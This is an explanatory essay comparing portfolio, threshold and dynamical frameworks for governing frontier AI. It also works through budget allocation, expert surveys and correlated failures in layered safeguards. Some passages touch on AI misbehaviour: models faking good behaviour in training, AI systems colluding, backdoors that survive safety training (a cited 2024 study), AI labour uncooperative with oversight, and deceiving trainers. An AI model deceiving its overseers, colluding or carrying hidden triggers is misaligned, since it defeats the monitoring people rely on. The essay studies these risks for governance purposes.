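# Portfolio, threshold and dynamical approaches to governing advanced AI

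## What question does each of the three frameworks try to answer?

AI governance consists of the laws, institutions, spending decisions and voluntary promises people use to try to shape how artificial intelligence is developed and used. *Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023), a review of research on the subject, defines it broadly enough to include informal norms as well as law, and future AI systems as well as existing ones. A measure is one governance action, such as an audit requirement, an export control or a research grant.

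The three frameworks address different questions about governing the most capable AI systems over the long term. A portfolio approach is used to decide how to divide limited effort among many measures. A threshold approach is used to decide which observed event should trigger which response. A dynamical approach is used to work out how a measure would change the path of AI development. These labels group work from a scattered literature, and few authors compare all three.

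### The systems, the dangers and the people who can act

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing code, summarising a contract and planning an experiment, while a narrow one might only play chess. Because the definition is relative, a model can stop counting as frontier when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed. Deciding exactly which models a rule covers requires a stricter definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside inspection of AI companies, counts models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months. Under the Forum's definition, very few models would qualify after a year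 in which test scores barely improved.

Three kinds of severe risk come up repeatedly. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts from more than 30 countries and international organisations advised on, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. In misuse, someone deliberately uses an AI system to cause harm, for instance by writing malware or getting help with a biological weapon. In loss of control, one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way of regaining it. In a passive version of this, people hand over so many decisions to AI that their own control weakens. Structural harm comes from the widespread use of AI in a society, and could include large job losses or a decline in people's ability to form their own judgements. Bengio and colleagues call this "systemic risk", but the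 European Union's AI Act uses that phrase for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, so "structural harm" is less likely to cause confusion.

Developers, states, international bodies and funders can all act on these risks. Developers decide what to train, how to test it and whether to release it. States can pass laws, control exports, assign liability and use their purchasing power. International bodies can set common standards and host agreements, though they mostly rely on states to enforce them. Funders, including public agencies, companies and philanthropies, cannot compel anyone, but they influence which research and defences exist. Maas's longer list of actors includes chip and cloud suppliers, standard-setting organisations, universities and the press.

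The differences matter because a decision has to be made by someone with the power to carry it out. A company can delay its own model but not a rival's. A philanthropy can't impose export controls, even if it concludes that they are the most valuable measure available.

### Deciding without agreed odds

Decisions about frontier AI are made under deep uncertainty, which means the parties do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities. A casino, by contrast, does not know which number will come up next, but it knows the odds and can run a business on them. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, adds to the definition disagreement over how to value the possible outcomes.

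People disagree about AI in all of these ways. Some experts expect AI systems that do AI research to speed up progress dramatically, while others expect bottlenecks to hold them back, which is partly a dispute about the model. People who share a model may still assign different probabilities to its outcomes. And people who agree on both may still differ over how much economic growth they would give up to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

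Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, trace the difficulty to the behaviour of complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce effects that are hard to infer from the parts. A model's training error falls along a fairly regular curve as developers add data and computing power, but the specific abilities it gains are hard to predict. Feedback makes this worse, because text that today's models write ends up in the training data of later ones, along with its errors. By the time officials understand a capability and its consequences, it may be too late to intervene effectively. Bengio and colleagues describe a closely related problem, the "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence leave people unprotected in the meantime.

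Planners who accept deep uncertainty avoid relying entirely on the most likely future. They may look for plans that hold up tolerably well across many futures. This is the aim of robust decision making, a method that RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) associates with fields such as water and energy planning. They may also choose signposts, which are observable signs, chosen in advance, that an assumption behind a plan is failing. For example, a ministry whose plan assumes that only three companies can afford to train frontier models might choose the appearance of a fourth as a signpost.

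### What "long-term" means

A long-term effect is one that lasts, which depends little on how long the action behind it takes. If a five-year inspection programme cuts AI-enabled fraud, but fraud returns to its old level when the programme closes, the programme has had no long-term effect on fraud. By contrast, a company can decide over one weekend to publish a model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) for anyone to download, and the effect is long-term because nobody can recall them afterwards. Long-term effects can also be bad, as when nobody manages to repeal a bad law. Judging measures by their long-term effects means looking past next year's harm, though that harm still counts.

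A ball rolling in a landscape with two valleys illustrates most of the dynamical vocabulary. The grass is thick, so the ball rolls slowly and its position alone determines where it goes next. That position is the *state* of the system, meaning what an observer needs to know about it now to work out what it will do next. The *trajectory* is the path the state follows over time, here the ball's path across the ground. Each valley floor is an *attractor*, a state or set of states that a system moves towards from nearby starting points and then stays near. Its *basin of attraction* is all the ground from which the ball ends up there, and a ridge separates the two basins.

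Now someone pushes the ball uphill and lets go. If it has not reached the ridge, it rolls back and the push eventually leaves no trace, but if it has crossed, it rolls down the far side without further help. A push over the ridge produces a *trajectory shift*, a change in a system's path that persists after the measure that caused it has ended. A nudge is enough when the ball starts near the ridge, but even a strong shove from the valley floor may have no lasting effect.

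The picture does not establish that AI development has valleys. A ball on level ground also stays wherever a push leaves it, so a change can last without there being two valleys. AI development has far more than two dimensions, and the ground itself may move.

### The mix, the trigger and the path

Suppose a government fears that a future model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

Officials who take a portfolio approach would begin with a budget. A portfolio is a set of measures chosen together, each given a share of effort. The shares, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, are non-negative and add up to 1. The officials might divide their money among the screening of DNA orders, networks that detect outbreaks early, vaccine stockpiles, and research on making models refuse dangerous requests. Effort can also mean staff or political attention, which are also limited.

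"Chosen together" matters in that definition because the value of one measure can depend on the others. Some measures depend on others to work. *AI Preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, proposes a package of twenty measures meant to perform well across five different AI futures. One is a jointly governed public laboratory that would train its own models, and another is meant to provide the computing capacity the laboratory would need. Other measures back each other up. Defence in depth uses several safeguards in sequence, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. It works less well when the safeguards are prone to correlated failure, which means failing at the same time from a shared cause. For example, two monitoring tools built on the same underlying model could well miss the same attack.

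To choose a mix, the officials need a list of candidate measures, some idea of what extra effort on each would achieve, and some idea of which ones depend on each other or would fail together. They can do this without foreseeing any particular event. But the resulting allocation does not by itself specify which observation should make them change it.

The threshold approach begins with that observation. A threshold is a set level of some indicator at which obligations change. A trigger is the observed event, usually the crossing of a threshold, that sets off a response fixed in advance. An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated action if a stated threshold is crossed. It has the form "if *I* ≥ *T*, then do *R*", where *I* is the indicator, *T* the threshold and *R* the response. In the biological case, testers might compare novices who have the model with novices who have only an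 internet connection. If the novices with the model plan laboratory work better by more than an agreed margin, the developer delays the release until it has added safeguards.

Much of the difficulty lies in choosing *I*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the usual choice in frontier AI, a capability threshold, as a level of performance or capability that triggers specific mitigations. A risk threshold is more directly tied to harm. Bengio and colleagues define it as a limit, in numbers or words, that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk and triggers particular actions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers thresholds based on the developer, the impact observed after release, or training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Training compute is by far the most common measure in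 existing policy.

An indicator can measure the speed of AI progress as well as the level of capability. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) bases its proposed thresholds for cyber and biological misuse on expected harm, but bases those for AI that automates AI research on the observed rate of AI progress. A pace limit goes further and restricts how fast capabilities may grow, rather than what level they may reach.

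People who set a trigger don't have to predict when a model will cross the threshold, but they need an indicator that tracks the danger, a way to measure it in time, and a response that somebody is able and willing to carry out. They also have to decide how much evidence is enough to show that the indicator has reached the threshold. Kolt and colleagues point out that waiting for complete evidence can use up the period in which a response would still work. Even a well-made trigger doesn't settle what to do below the threshold, how to divide a budget, or where AI development goes once the response is in place.

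Officials who take a dynamical approach would compare how a situation develops with and without a measure. They would describe the situation by a state, which might include how capable the models are, how strong the biological defences are and how many people have access to each. They would then write down how these quantities affect one another, in the form *x*(*t*+1) = *F*(*x*(*t*), *u*(*t*)), where the rule *F* gives the next state from the present state *x* and the measures *u* now in force. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) presents the approach as a change of question, from how risky an AI system is to how an intervention reshapes the dynamics of the system around it. For example, a grant for tools that find software flaws might help defenders this year and then, as the technique spreads, help attackers too. A one-off estimate of the grant's benefit could easily miss the later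 effect.

Dynamical models track very different variables. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, looks at the AI labour that builds future AI and centres on the share of that labour that is uncooperative with human oversight. *Systems dynamics model for pausing AI* describes a tool built from stocks, like the water in a bath, and flows, like the taps and drain that change its level. The user raises or lowers one variable and sees how another changes over time. The results depend entirely on the model's assumptions, many of which are deeply uncertain.

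Anyone who works this way needs to know in advance, at least roughly, which quantities make up the state, how they affect one another, where the system is now, and whether there is a ridge nearby. With that knowledge, a model can show which attractor a measure leads towards, but not which attractor people ought to prefer. EleutherAI explicitly sets that question aside and models whether AI stays cooperative with oversight, rather than whether the outcome is good all things considered. Who should pay for a measure and who has the authority to impose it are separate questions.

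### Mixed proposals and other ways of sorting the field

Real proposals mix these approaches. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) combines risk tiers and conditional controls, which work much like thresholds, with defence in depth and repeated revision. *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, a companion piece to the EleutherAI model, sketches a scheme with green, orange and red zones. Leaving the green zone would be a trigger for a policy response, but a dynamical model would estimate which zone the world is in. A single measure can also fit all three approaches. An audit requirement, for example, can take up a share of a regulator's budget, come into force when a model crosses a threshold, and affect what developers build for years afterwards.

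Maas's review sorts the field differently, by the kind of work researchers do. Problem-clarifying research maps what Maas calls strategic parameters, the features of the world that determine what sort of challenge AI governance is: how the technology will develop, who will build and deploy it, and when intervention is likely to be workable. Option-identifying research covers the actors, the levers each holds, and how others might influence those actors. Prescriptive research sets priorities and proposes concrete policies. On that scheme, most dynamical models would count as problem-clarifying work, while a recommended portfolio and a proposed if-then commitment would both be prescriptive, even though they address different decisions.

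*AI Governance at the Frontier*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares five US-centred proposals using another set of categories. It covers which risks matter, who should have primary oversight, who is given tasks, and whether the proposed tools would achieve their objectives. Two threshold proposals could have opposite answers to all of these questions.

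## How would a government or funder choose a portfolio of AI policies?

The officials in the earlier biosecurity example have a budget *B* to divide among *n* candidate measures. They spend *x*₁ on the first, *x*₂ on the second, and so on up to *xₙ*. The amounts must add up to *B*, and the officials want the combination that leaves the lowest risk, *R*(*x*₁, …, *xₙ*). Dividing each amount by *B* gives the shares *w*₁ to *wₙ*. A computer could solve this allocation problem quickly if the function *R* were known, but nobody knows it, so most of the work is estimating *R*.

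### What carries over from finance

The economist Harry Markowitz worked out the mathematics of investment portfolios in 1952. Investors commonly measure risk by variance, which is how widely returns spread around their average. The variance of a whole portfolio is

σₚ² = Σᵢ Σⱼ *wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ σᵢ σⱼ*

Here *wᵢ* is the share of the money in asset *i*, and *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of that asset's return, which measures how much the return typically varies. The correlation *ρᵢⱼ* ranges from −1, when two assets always move in opposite directions, to 1, when they always move together. The double sum covers every pair of assets, including each asset paired with itself, which contributes *wᵢ²σᵢ²*.

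Suppose an investor splits their money equally between two assets whose returns each have a standard deviation of 20%. The portfolio's standard deviation is also 20% if the correlation between the returns is 1, but about 14% if it is 0. In either case, the portfolio's expected return is the average of the two assets' expected returns. If those are equal, the investor can therefore get a steadier return by holding both uncorrelated assets, without lowering the expected return.

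A funder trying to prevent a catastrophe benefits much less from this. Accepting a lower average result in exchange for lower variance makes sense only if you are risk-averse, meaning you prefer a certain gain to a gamble with the same average. Suppose one programme is sure to cut the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, while another has a 50% chance of cutting it by 2.4 points and a 50% chance of having no effect, for an average cut of 1.2 points. A risk-neutral funder, who cares only about the average, would put everything into the second programme as long as returns stayed constant.

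For a single all-or-nothing catastrophe, even a risk-averse funder should usually judge portfolios by the average probability of catastrophe. An even chance of facing a 10% risk or a 6% risk is the same as an 8% risk, so narrowing the spread around 8% doesn't make anyone safer. Risk aversion does matter when disasters vary in size, since a government may reasonably consider one disaster that kills a million people worse than a thousand disasters that each kill a thousand.

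The case for spreading effort therefore has to rest on other reasons, the most general of which is diminishing returns. A small investor can buy more of a stock without lowering its return, but the fiftieth auditor at an AI company probably finds less than the first.

Another reason to combine policies is that some depend on others to work well. *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), a list by an employee of the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy, recommends tracking advanced chips, because developers could otherwise use undeclared chips to escape other rules on computing power. It also recommends licences for frontier models, because security requirements would be hard to implement without them. This doesn't favour an even spread, though, because if two measures work only together, the funder should fund both or neither.

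Some measures are also worth having because they keep options open. A power cut-off for large computing clusters might be essential in a few futures, even though it would do nothing in most. Muehlhauser thinks creating the ability to slow AI during the most dangerous period is more important than slowing it now. A funder who compared measures only by how much they would reduce risk next year would miss this value.

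### Ten units and three measures

Suppose a government or funder has a budget of 10 units to divide among three measures: audits of AI models, information security at AI companies, and screening of DNA orders. Suppose that spending *x* units on a measure cuts the probability of catastrophe by *a* × ln(1 + *x*) percentage points, where ln is the natural logarithm and *a* is larger for more effective measures. Suppose also that the three reductions add up. These numbers are invented to show the method.

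Let *a* be 0.6 for audits, 0.4 for information security and 0.3 for screening. The first unit spent on audits then cuts risk by about 0.42 points, and the fifth by only 0.11. A little more money for a measure cuts risk at the rate *a* / (1 + *x*) per unit. The best allocation makes this rate equal for every measure that receives money, because otherwise the funder could cut risk further by moving money to a measure with a higher rate. With 10 units to spend, the best allocation is 5 for audits, 3 for security and 2 for screening. The rates 0.6/6, 0.4/4 and 0.3/3 all equal 0.1, and the total reduction is 1.96 points. Moving one whole unit from screening to audits would gain 0.09 points of risk reduction and lose 0.12.

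Now suppose that audits turn out to be half as effective as the funder thought.

| Measure | Original *a* | Best allocation | Revised *a* | New best allocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 0.6 | 5.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |
| Information security | 0.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
| DNA screening | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Funding for audits falls by two-fifths, and audits drop from first place to a tie for last. This seems a serious problem for the whole approach, because real estimates of *a* are mostly guesses and could easily be off by a factor of two.

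But the funder loses little if the estimate for audits is wrong. If audits are half as effective as estimated, the old allocation still cuts risk by 1.42 points, compared with 1.48 for the new one. Near the best allocation, each measure reduces risk by a similar amount per extra dollar, so moving money between them makes little difference. Under the original estimates, even an equal three-way split, which requires no estimates, achieves 97% of the best possible reduction, while spending everything on audits achieves 73%.

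This reply works only when the errors are moderate. If security and screening were each a tenth as effective as first estimated, the funder should spend all ten units on audits. The 5–3–2 allocation would then achieve only 81% of the best reduction, and the equal split 68%. The problem is worse if a measure does harm, because every unit spent on it raises risk. So a funder should probably worry more about whether a measure is nearly useless or harmful than about whether one good measure is 50% better than another.

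A related complaint is that portfolio thinking can justify a little of everything. In this example, a fourth measure with an *a* of 0.05 would get nothing, because its first unit of spending would cut risk more slowly than the last unit spent elsewhere. But this result depends on the modeller's choice of curve. If the example had used square roots instead of logarithms, the first small amount spent on any measure would have had an enormous rate of return, so every measure would have received something.

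Many measures also have start-up costs. An inspection office with two employees may achieve nothing, and the returns to further hiring rise until it has enough staff to carry out inspections. Spreading a budget thinly across ten such offices could waste all of it.

### Where the lists come from

People have produced many lists of AI measures since 2023 and very few values of *a*.

Muehlhauser's colleague Holden Karnofsky wrote one of the early lists, *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, in 2023. Misaligned AI pursues goals its developers did not intend. Karnofsky uses "playbook" to mean a set of actions that can each improve the odds, so people can try several and do more of what works. He uses "plan" for situations where people will almost certainly fail unless they achieve several specific things.

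If success needs three independent steps, each with a 50% chance, the overall chance is one in eight. Making one step certain doubles that to one in four, but achieves nothing if another step is impossible. In a playbook, by contrast, the gains come closer to adding up, as in the ten-unit example.

Karnofsky's playbook has four parts: research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. For each, Karnofsky asks how a small success would help, and whether a very large one could put the world in a good position even if the other three were going badly. Karnofsky concedes that information security largely fails the second test. The parts also help each other. For example, if alignment researchers convincingly showed that a model was deceiving its trainers, the case for standards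 would be stronger. But the careful company could do great harm if its leaders proved untrustworthy.

The main dispute is over what happens by default. Karnofsky sees a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field grows little from here. People who think failure is almost certain by default have good reason to want a plan.

Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, from April 2023, are more specific. Besides chip tracking, licences and cut-offs, they include:

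- export controls on powerful models
- security features built into chips
- security and testing requirements for frontier models
- public funding for alignment research and for defensive security research
- an antitrust exemption that would let companies cooperate on safety
- incident reporting and clearer liability for harm

The list is in no particular order and gives no costs. Muehlhauser presents the ideas as personal and tentative, and warns that any of them might do net harm. According to a footnote, Muehlhauser had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip manufacturing and AI research a year earlier, but by the time of the list weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring powerful AI sooner. Such a revision changes the sign of *a*, which damages an allocation much more than halving *a* would.

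A more recent American list is much shorter. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures, Marsh makes just two recommendations and calls the rest of near-term policy confusing. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) Marsh argues that some proposals look excellent until someone traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

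Other researchers have tried to compile a comprehensive list of mitigations. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, collects 831 from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025 and sorts them into four categories and 23 subcategories. The largest subcategory is testing and auditing, with 127 entries, followed by risk management with 125. The documents rarely mention aligning the models.

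These counts can't serve as weights. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that frequency does not necessarily reflect importance, and several of the 13 documents drew on the same earlier proposals, so one idea can be counted many times. Many entries don't specify which risk they address. A funder can use the database to check for missing options, but would have to find every value of *a* elsewhere.

Work in 2026 has mostly extended the mapping. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) classifies more than 1,000 governance documents by the risks, actors and industries they cover. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the coverage of federal documents with what experts worry about. A gap between the two suggests where to look for neglected measures, though a risk may be neglected because nobody has found anything useful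 to do about it.

*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores proposals on how strongly they emphasise safety, national security, civil rights, competition and industrial policy. The tool is designed to show a proposal's priorities and deliberately does not measure its effectiveness. It is useful at an earlier stage, when a government is still deciding which harms to include in *R*.

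### Asking experts what works

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to measuring effectiveness by surveying experts. They invited 303, and 76 completed the survey. Each rated the effectiveness of 27 measures that AI developers could take against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Each also chose the ten measures they thought would work best in combination.

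Reporting safety incidents and sharing security information did best in the individual ratings, where 70% to 91% of the experts, depending on the risk, agreed that it would be effective. Independent audits before release got 62% to 87%, but experts included them in combinations most often (64%). The only other measures in at least half of the combinations were incident reporting (55%), whistleblower protections (54%) and risk assessments before release (53%).

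If the experts had chosen their ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared in about 37% of the combinations. They chose audits much more often than that, and chose "unlearning" techniques, which try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, only 9% of the time. Most of the 27 measures fell in between, so the survey is useful for identifying the most and least favored measures but provides little information about the rest.

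Opinions also depended heavily on the risk. About 66% thought advanced information security would help against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but only 36% thought it would help against bias. The share who thought unlearning would help ranged from 50% for those same threats to 16% for risks to democratic processes. A funder therefore can't score a measure without first deciding how much each harm matters.

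Uuk and colleagues generously told survey participants to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that a competent regulator oversaw it. They did not ask about cost. Only about 8% of respondents worked in industry, where people might have had more to say about cost and implementation. The share of experts who agree that a measure works also doesn't show how much risk it removes, since they might all agree that it helps slightly.

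The combinations do address another objection to portfolios, that measures interact and so can't be scored individually. When the experts had to choose a set, for example, bans on high-stakes uses rose in the ranking and access for outside researchers fell, perhaps because researcher access adds less once audits are in place. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the shifts might also be noise, since the survey was long and complicated.

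Scoring every combination is impractical, because there are more than 8 million ways to choose ten measures from 27. But a funder could start with the 351 pairs, discard those with no plausible connection, and ask experts how much each remaining measure adds to a package that already contains the others. This would also help identify measures that are likely to fail together.

The largest recent survey has a similar gap. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which participants could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. The experts estimated the probability that each of 24 risks would lead to catastrophe (harm on the scale of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses) within five years. They gave one estimate assuming business as usual and another assuming that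 companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

The estimates for dangerous AI capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%, and those for harmful competition between developers fell from 16.6% to about 7%. All 24 risks stayed at 5% or above. These figures suggest that experts expect mitigation to help substantially but still leave a great deal of danger. The estimates can't guide an allocation, because Saeri and colleagues described the mitigation efforts only briefly and accept that experts may have pictured different policies. Some estimates may also have fallen furthest because they started highest.

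Forecasts about a specific package of policies are more useful, because a funder can compare the expected reduction in a particular harm with the package's cost. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters about the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median specialist put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the same study, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level if the models had safeguards and orders for DNA and similar material had to be screened. That implies the package would reduce the annual risk by up to about 1.2 percentage points, though the estimate still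 rests on opinion.

### How big should the whole budget be?

The ten-unit example took the budget as given. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats it as the thing to choose. In this economic model, a society divides its income between consumption now and reducing a one-off risk of extinction from AI. The risk arrives at the end of a period, which is ten years in the main case. Spending *x* leaves a risk of

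δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

where δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and α sets how quickly money removes that fraction. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. Society should keep spending until a further dollar's worth of safety is worth only as much as a dollar's worth of consumption.

Jones rearranges this condition into a useful rule of thumb. If *s* is the share of income spent on safety, then

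*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in risk from a 1% rise in spending. American agencies typically value a life at around $10 million, which is about 180 years of average consumption. If the risk is 1% and effectiveness is only 0.01, multiplying the risk, the effectiveness and the value of a life gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%. So it could be worth spending 1.8% of national income even if the spending is this ineffective.

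The main calculation uses less pessimistic assumptions about how much spending can reduce risk. It assumes that the risk before any spending, δ₀, is 1%, that half of this is removable, and that spending one full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. Optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, optimal spending drops to 5.9%. The main calculation gives no weight to future people, and counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the optimum to 29.5%.

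Jones then ran the model 10 million times with parameters drawn from wide ranges. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33%, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones argued for spending at least 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year, and said the right figure was far above current spending.

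The argument that life is valuable enough to justify large sums is strong, and it doesn't need an extreme estimate of the risk. The weak point is α, the fraction of AI risk that a year's GDP would remove. Nobody has data on it, and the best amount to spend ranges from zero to a large part of the economy depending on the guess. The 8.1% figure averages the best choices of 10 million societies that each know their own parameters, but a real government has to pick one budget without knowing them, so its best choice could be different.

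Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similarly large figure using a different method. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, even using the lowest risk estimates from AI experts. But they assume that the payment would make a good outcome certain. Their figure is therefore the most that removing the risk would be worth, and it doesn't show that any policy could remove it.

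Shulman and Thornley argue more generally that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appeal to the distant future. Together these works make a good case that a budget near zero is too low, but they don't show which measures a government should fund. Jones's *x* combines all spending on "mitigation" into one amount, and if officials spend it on useless measures, the real α will be close to zero and so will the justified budget.

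### Spending early or late

Deciding what share of the budget each measure gets doesn't determine which to do first. Some measures depend on others. For example, a regulator that wants to license large computing clusters needs a way to find out who has them. To decide the rest of the order, a funder can treat early and late spending on the same measure as separate items in the portfolio and compare what each achieves.

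*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) does this for a single AI company. The model covers a period of rapid progress that lasts 18 months at full speed, during which the company gives 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the danger in every later month. A regulator wants more safety research and has to take the computing power for it from other uses, with the least loss of service to customers for each unit of danger removed. The equal-rates rule applies here too, with lost service in place of money.

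Taking the computing power from customers leaves the pace of progress unchanged. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up but makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that the research would eventually free. In the main case, customers are the better source if they would receive more than 63.5% of the computing power once the period ends. Below that, capability research should contribute too. Gan also finds that capability research becomes the better source if it initially uses more than about 64% of the company's computing power, and notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers.

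In the model, it is better to start safety research early, because knowledge gained in the first month protects all the months that follow, while computing power becomes more valuable to customers as AI models improve. If customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the period, safety research concentrated early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting probability is lower. Gan assumes the starting probabilities, so the useful result is the size of the reduction, not the level.

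Older economic models of growth and risk often imply the opposite, that societies should devote more of their effort to safety as they get richer. Gan traces the difference to three assumptions: the danger ends when the period of rapid progress does, a given amount of customer service counts equally at every date, and safety knowledge depends on the share of computing power devoted to it, not the amount. A government that expected the danger to last for decades would have less reason to hurry.

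A funder may not have to wait for good estimates before choosing what share to spend on safety. Gan tested rules that fix a constant share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Committing early had little downside in the cases tested, unless the safety research also made AI more capable. In that case, learning about the effect changed which allocations were feasible for the regulator. Gan's period begins when an AI system that can automate coding arrives, so a real government would still need a way to recognise when a company had reached that milestone.

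## Do several safeguards protect better than one?

The ten-unit example added up what each measure achieved. Defence in depth is meant to achieve more than that sum, because harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. The probabilities of failure then multiply, so several mediocre safeguards can together beat one very good one. But this works only if the safeguards are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of another more likely.

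### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose three layers of protection each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). To match that, a single safeguard would have to fail a hundred times less often than each of these layers does.

Now suppose that a shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all three layers depend on, defeats all of them 2% of the time. Each layer still fails 10% of the time overall. In the 98% of cases without the shared cause, each layer fails independently with probability *q*, where 0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10. That makes *q* about 8.2%. The probability that all three fail is then

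0.02 + 0.98*q*³ ≈ 0.0205

or about 2.05%, some twenty times the figure for independent layers.

Almost all of the 2.05% total comes from the shared cause, so adding layers or lowering *q* barely helps. A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total to 2.00%, and halving *q* would lower it by about as much. Halving the probability of the shared cause to 1%, with each layer still failing 10% of the time, would lower the total to 1.07%.

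A company that tests its layers one at a time can't tell the two situations apart, because each layer fails 10% of the time in both. It has to test the layers on the same attempts. When two monitoring tools each miss 100 of the same 1,000 staged attacks, about 10 attacks should get past both if the failures are independent. If 60 do, the tools share a weakness. Such tests need many trials when the claimed failure rate is low. To be 95% confident that joint failures happen less than 0.1% of the time, a company needs about 3,000 realistic trials with no joint failures.

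### Which alignment techniques fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked for shared weaknesses in seven alignment techniques. They listed seven failure modes, which are conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing, and judged which techniques each condition threatens.

Some of the techniques are close to what companies already do. In training with human feedback, a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. AI feedback replaces or supplements those ratings with ones from a model that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.

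The other approaches would change more. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a person splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can do, and developers train a stronger system on the results. Scientist AI is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

In this table of their judgements, "yes" means that the condition threatens the technique.

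| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | No | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Models learn early to fake good behaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
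| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Checking work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Good behaviour in training carries over badly to new situations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are all easy to adopt, and all three could fail under the same five conditions. Under those conditions, a company that used all three might be little better protected than a company that used only one.

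Debate and representation engineering make a much better pair, because only bad generalisation (the last row) threatens both. But Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that used debate, and they leave open whether the two techniques are compatible. Representation engineering and Scientist AI have no definite weakness in common, but Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so a company that built it could fall behind. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed to try.

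They conclude that the techniques share many failure modes, and that if they do tend to fail together, the risk of catastrophe is much higher than it may seem. They advise researchers to favour techniques with unusual failure modes, often even over more reliable ones, and to keep some methods in reserve in case conditions change.

Some experimental evidence supports the worry. Dung and Mai cite a 2024 study in which Hubinger and colleagues tested models with a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour. Human feedback, training on examples of good behaviour and training against attacks could together fail to remove the backdoor.

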